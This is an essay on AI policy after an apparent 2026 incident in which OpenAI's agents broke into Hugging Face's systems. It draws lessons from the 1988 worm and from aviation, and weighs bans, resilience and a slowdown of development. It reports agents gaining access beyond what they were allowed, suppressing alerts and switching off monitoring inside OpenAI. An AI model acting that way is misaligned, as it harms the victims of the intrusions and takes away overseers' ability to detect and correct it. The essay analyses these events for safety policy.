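Critics say that companies disclosed too little and too late. Besides the wiki episode, they can cite the July attack, which was larger and more serious than OpenAI's first account suggested, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). The former OpenAI employee whose essay appeared in DT Next writes that the company left out one incident even when 31 members of Congress asked. He also reports an allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that the company pressed employees to limit an investigation. In his account, Anthropic and Meta did no better, because they noticed their own hacking incidents only after OpenAI's became public and have published much less about them.

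Mickens calls it "very commendable" that OpenAI and Anthropic published reports they could have kept to themselves, though he adds that outsiders can't fully verify them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the public reacted fiercely while the harm was still small, and that this is how a society should learn about a new danger. Within five months of the attack, companies had paused training, the federal government had demanded documents and several states had gone to court. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

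The reaction depended on luck. Hugging Face, an AI company, uses AI to defend itself, which the Institute for Security and Technology thinks may have made the intrusion easier to detect. If the agents had chosen a firm with weaker defences, the public might have heard nothing in July, because OpenAI itself didn't yet know there was anything to disclose.

A harsh reaction to one disclosure can also discourage the next. OpenAI complains that California's suit singles it out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has published more about its incidents than Anthropic or Meta. A lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer to look less hard for incidents.

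### The worm of 1988

Computer security went through something similar in 1988. On 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. He wanted to measure the size of the network. A mistake in the code made the program overwhelm the computers it reached, and within hours it had infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet.

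Nobody was in charge of the response, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's essay on normal accidents. Administrators and researchers, most of them strangers, warned each other through whatever channels still worked and took the program apart overnight. They succeeded largely because a few of them had each other's phone numbers. Five days later, officials and researchers met to review what had happened and agreed that someone needed to be responsible next time.

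Carnegie Mellon University's Computer Emergency Response Team was publicly announced five weeks after the worm. It had four part-time workers, some with no background in security. One team couldn't cover a growing international network, and other teams had to learn whom to trust with news of an unrepaired flaw. The essay cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who found that trust was a harder problem than technology. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no response team. A working network of response teams, with common standards, accreditation and joint drills, took about 15 years to build and was still a patchwork.

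Institutions therefore did learn from an accident that did limited damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only the announcement came quickly. The essay concludes that institutions won't have most of two decades to respond to AI. Unlike AI, Morris's program did not improve while the teams were organising. But the comparison also favours the optimists in one respect, because the defenders then had no AI to help them find flaws, whereas OpenAI did when it tested its defences in September.

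### What aviation did differently

Airlines once competed by neglecting safety too. Today a manufacturer can't sell an airliner for passenger service until a regulator has certified the design, and the regulator can ground every aircraft of that type. In the United States, an agency that neither makes the rules nor runs an airline investigates crashes and has the legal power to obtain evidence. Flight recorders preserve evidence of what happened even when nobody survives.

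Aviation also found a way to learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same high ground six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's. In 1976 the government opened a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report mistakes to the authority that licenses them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

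OpenAI likewise saw the agents' message board early on, but word of it never reached the people responsible for later tests. AI has no equivalent of the NASA system. It also has no equivalent of the crash investigators, because METR and Redwood Research could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

Safety rules took hold in aviation partly because crashes are hard to hide. Passengers can see the danger and stop flying, and airlines that fly the same aircraft share an interest in finding its faults. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the developer may not notice, the victim may not know whom to blame, and customers may keep using the product. More of the pressure to apply safeguards therefore has to come from regulation than it did in aviation, where publicity supplied much of it.

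Strong aviation rules also took a long time to develop. The United States began regulating aviation in 1926 but created its present regulator only in 1958, after a collision over the Grand Canyon had killed 128 people. Strong rules can also weaken. The regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft kept flying between the two crashes. But once regulators grounded it, Boeing could not decide when the problem was solved, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. OpenAI, by contrast, set the length of its own pauses, and the one in August lasted two weeks.

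Some of aviation's methods would be easy to copy because they need no scientific discovery. The former OpenAI employee wants companies to keep records of their models' behaviour that nobody can alter undetected, which would serve as a flight recorder, and to check any change to an alarm system before it takes effect. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

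## Would strong intervention work, and what would it cost?

Most AI rules now in force require disclosure, but Derek Thompson thinks governments need much stronger powers, including the power to keep dangerous products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan think such powers would have major drawbacks and soon stop working.

Thompson calls their original essay one of the best and wisest he has seen about AI. He accepts that earlier technologies also produced bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and contests between lockmakers and lockpickers. But he thinks AI differs because it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and because, unlike cars, it may learn to improve itself.

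### One chokepoint

In their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against nonproliferation, or preventing harm by limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments could enforce it to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are widely known, and rival states can match the leading models within months. A policy that depends on one chokepoint fails once somebody gets past it, which a cheaper way of training models might make possible.

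Kapoor and Narayanan also expect enforcement to spread. Licensing the leading American companies would achieve little if anyone could download a comparable model, so governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable models, and eventually what researchers may publish. Each new digital technology with dangerous uses would bring similar demands. They therefore ask supporters of strong intervention where the restrictions should end.

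Thompson doesn't say, but Scher and colleagues do in their draft treaty, and its restrictions on research support much of the warning. Scher and colleagues agree with Kapoor and Narayanan about what enforcement requires, but think it is justified.

Historical examples offer some support to both sides. The US government once treated encryption software as a dangerous export, proposed requiring every product to let officials read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Protesters printed the source code of one encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and later governments removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But the FBI's surveillance powers grew when terrorists began using dynamite, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the public accepted this expansion.

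The encryption case is a good guide to open-weight models, because a published model, like published code, can spread faster than officials can stop it. But training a new leading model takes a data centre, so the comparison is poor there. Society could also have survived a mistake about encryption, while supporters of a ban doubt it could survive one about superintelligence.

### How long a lead lasts

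Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that there is no bottleneck is only partly right. Aguirre would enforce limits through the few companies that make specialised AI chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the biggest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4. For now, governments can tell who is able to build the most capable models.

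But they can't keep a given level of ability behind that barrier for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score and estimates how many arithmetic operations the model's training took.

| Model | Released | Operations used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
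| Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 far outscored GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of the computation, and nearly matched GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth. It also used fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which the House bill's pause would generally begin, so the pause would not have applied to it. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of uranium, but nobody knows of a fixed minimum of computation for a dangerous model.

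The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic proposes reviewing such thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do. These changes would catch efficient models, but only once those models exist.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three months. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though poor hosting of the open models may exaggerate the private result. Interconnects, an AI research newsletter, warns that such comparisons use simple standard software, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate coding tools.

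Even doubled, the lag is eight months, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that rivals need months rather than years. But this is the lag behind leaders that are still advancing. Some followers learn from the leaders' published methods or model outputs, so they might advance more slowly if the leaders stopped.

### Spreading the defences

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which protects people whether an attacker uses a leading model, an old one or no AI at all. Their main example is software that finds security flaws. "Fuzzers" feed a program unusual inputs to find what breaks it, and other tools work out which inputs would put it in a dangerous state. For years these tools have been better than people at parts of this work, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems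 they were testing.

In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and releasing fixes faster. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker who gets instructions from a chatbot still has to obtain equipment and learn to use it.

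The July attack showed that restrictions can also hurt defenders. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the break-in because it couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models, which both companies restrict in cybersecurity. He adds that the Czech company Aisle reproduced the flaw-finding results of Mythos, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, by building better software around a smaller, cheaper model.

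Schneier's evidence shows that companies can't keep hacking skills from the public for long, but it doesn't support his conclusion that every attempt at control is futile, including kill switches and pauses. OpenAI could have switched off its own agents in July regardless of which models were available in China. A delay of a few months is also useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and think that testing models before release could give defenders that time if it is done well.

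Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is hard to achieve in practice. Many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have poor defences, and protecting them requires money, legislation and cooperation between many authorities. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on this as underwhelming. A restriction on a few AI companies is easier to impose because a president can order it alone. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later feel forced into harsher and less effective measures.

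This makes the comparison between a resilience programme and a ban closer than it looks in theory. A resilience programme may be better than a ban that some people evade if it is well funded, but it won't protect anyone without funding.

### When the danger starts in the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defences against criminals would also be the main protection against misaligned AI. An agent pursuing a bad goal has to break into the same computers as a human attacker and get past the same financial and physical checks. Hugging Face, for instance, locked out OpenAI's agents much as it would have locked out a criminal gang.

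But installing every security update at a hospital does nothing about agents that gain control inside a developer's own systems, as some did at OpenAI. Resilience also depends on people remaining able to recover, so it suits a series of limited attacks much better than a single failure that leaves people unable to respond.

Some ways of building resilience could make loss of control more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models, which spreads power and gives more people the means to defend themselves. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend using such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

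Nonproliferation, by contrast, is weak against misuse, because a single criminal with a downloaded model may be enough to cause harm. It is better suited to preventing loss of control, because the first system able to escape lasting human control would probably come from one of the few companies with the largest data centres, and governments know where those are. Other developers will eventually reach the same level, so a limit creates a delay that helps only if somebody uses it.

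Allowing only a few companies to build advanced models also creates risks. Only those companies' researchers would be able to study the models closely. More businesses would depend on the same model and share its faults, just as computers running Microsoft Windows shared the flaws that let worms spread among them in the 2000s.

### Slowing without stopping

A slowdown might give safety researchers more time and sacrifice less than a ban would. AI industry employees asked for that option in their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

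Amodei did not sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that he said models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception and cyberattacks. He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might hijack large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

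The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check training and safety practices as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
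3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step is fairly mild and could begin at once. The second is harder because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. The third has the most effect on how long a slowdown can last.

A leading country that slows down alone can delay its own progress by no more than its lead before it falls behind. Suppose it is six months ahead and halves its speed while its rival continues as before. The rival catches up after a year, by which time the leader has made six months of progress instead of 12, gaining six months for safety work. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in six months, and the gain is the same.

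Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two", which is longer than a US lead over China of four to eight months. To keep the United States ahead, he would restrict China's access to chips and make leading models harder to steal or copy. These measures could lengthen the lead, but they also give China less reason to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

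*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for legislation. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed and China was determined to race. They disagree mainly about how quickly researchers can solve alignment. Chip controls might provide nearly enough time if it takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

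### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would meet for the dialogue by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and both published the commitment (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before a November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover ways of testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

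After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump still opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". The two countries are still arguing about chip exports. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

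An incident channel could be very useful if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered it. But nothing the two governments have announced limits development or lets either side inspect the other's data centres. A slowdown needs limits, along with inspections or some other way to tell whether the rival has slowed. The talks are a reason to think an agreement is possible, but only weak evidence that one is near.

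### When a limit is worth its cost

A limit on AI is worth its cost when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance of disaster without the limit, *q* is the fraction of that chance the limit removes, *L* is the loss in a disaster, and *C* is the loss from imposing the limit. Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 2, so the disaster is 50 times as bad as the limit. If the limit halves the chance of disaster, it is worth having when *p* is above 4%. If it removes only a tenth of the chance, *p* has to be above 20%.

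| What the limit does | *q* | Cost | Worth it if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of disaster | 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| Removes a tenth, because rivals get round it | 0.1 | 2 | 20% |
| Halves the chance, but concentrated power adds a 1% chance of an equal loss | 0.5 | 3 | 6% |
| Halves the chance left after resilience has removed 30% of it | 0.35 | 2 | 5.7% |
| Halves the chance, but lasts for decades and costs five times as much | 0.5 | 10 | 20% |

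People who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about the law. Someone who puts *p* at 10% should support the limit in the first, third and fourth rows and oppose it in the other two. Kapoor and Narayanan's points about chokepoints and open-weight models are mostly reasons to expect a low *q*, and those points would still matter if the danger were greater than the two of them think. Supporters of a ban need to show both that AI is dangerous and that the ban would hold.

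In this example, resilience only slightly raises the value of *p* needed to justify a limit. If resilience removed 80% of the danger, a limit that halved the rest would need *p* to be above 20%. The case for a limit is therefore strongest against dangers that resilience barely reduces, such as a sudden and permanent loss of control.

### Acting without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor reject using such calculations to set policy. Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are personal judgments, because there are no past cases to estimate from, as there are for car crashes, and no exact rules to calculate from, as there are in poker. These estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The other quantities are just as uncertain. A restriction might even increase the danger, which would make *q* negative. If someone counts extinction as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny *p* will justify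 almost any restriction. For example, raising *L* from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold in the first row from 4% to 0.04%.

Amodei adds that the risk isn't fixed, because it depends on how people build and govern AI. This is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of *p*, but the comparison can still be useful, because *q* is meant to measure how much a choice changes the risk.

Supporters of limits can reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that leaving development unrestricted also rests on a judgment about *p*, even if it is unstated. They can add that even governments that can't estimate the odds know that an unnecessary limit, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

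Narayanan and Kapoor object to strong intervention partly because they think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Powers that governments take in an emergency can also outlast it. These objections are strong against permanent controls over research, but weaker against a limit that expires unless a legislature renews it. An expiry date would reduce the harm done if the limit turned out to be a mistake, and legislators would have to look at the evidence again.

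### What both sides could support now

Some policies make sense whichever side is right about *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "no regret" policies, and they include:

- research on AI risks, and more technical expertise in government
- transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, with protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
- early warning systems and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents
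- defences against known dangers, and help for defenders who want to use AI
- international cooperation on AI

Amodei's embedded evaluators and the channel between Washington and Beijing would fit on this list. None of these measures stops anyone from building a model, so people who expect AI to remain a normal technology lose little by supporting them.

They would also make a later limit cheaper and more effective. A government that already knows which companies are training the largest models, and has independent evaluators inside them, could restrict one dangerous project instead of a whole industry and tell sooner whether the restriction was working. Without this, it would have to rely on the companies' own accounts or impose a much broader ban.
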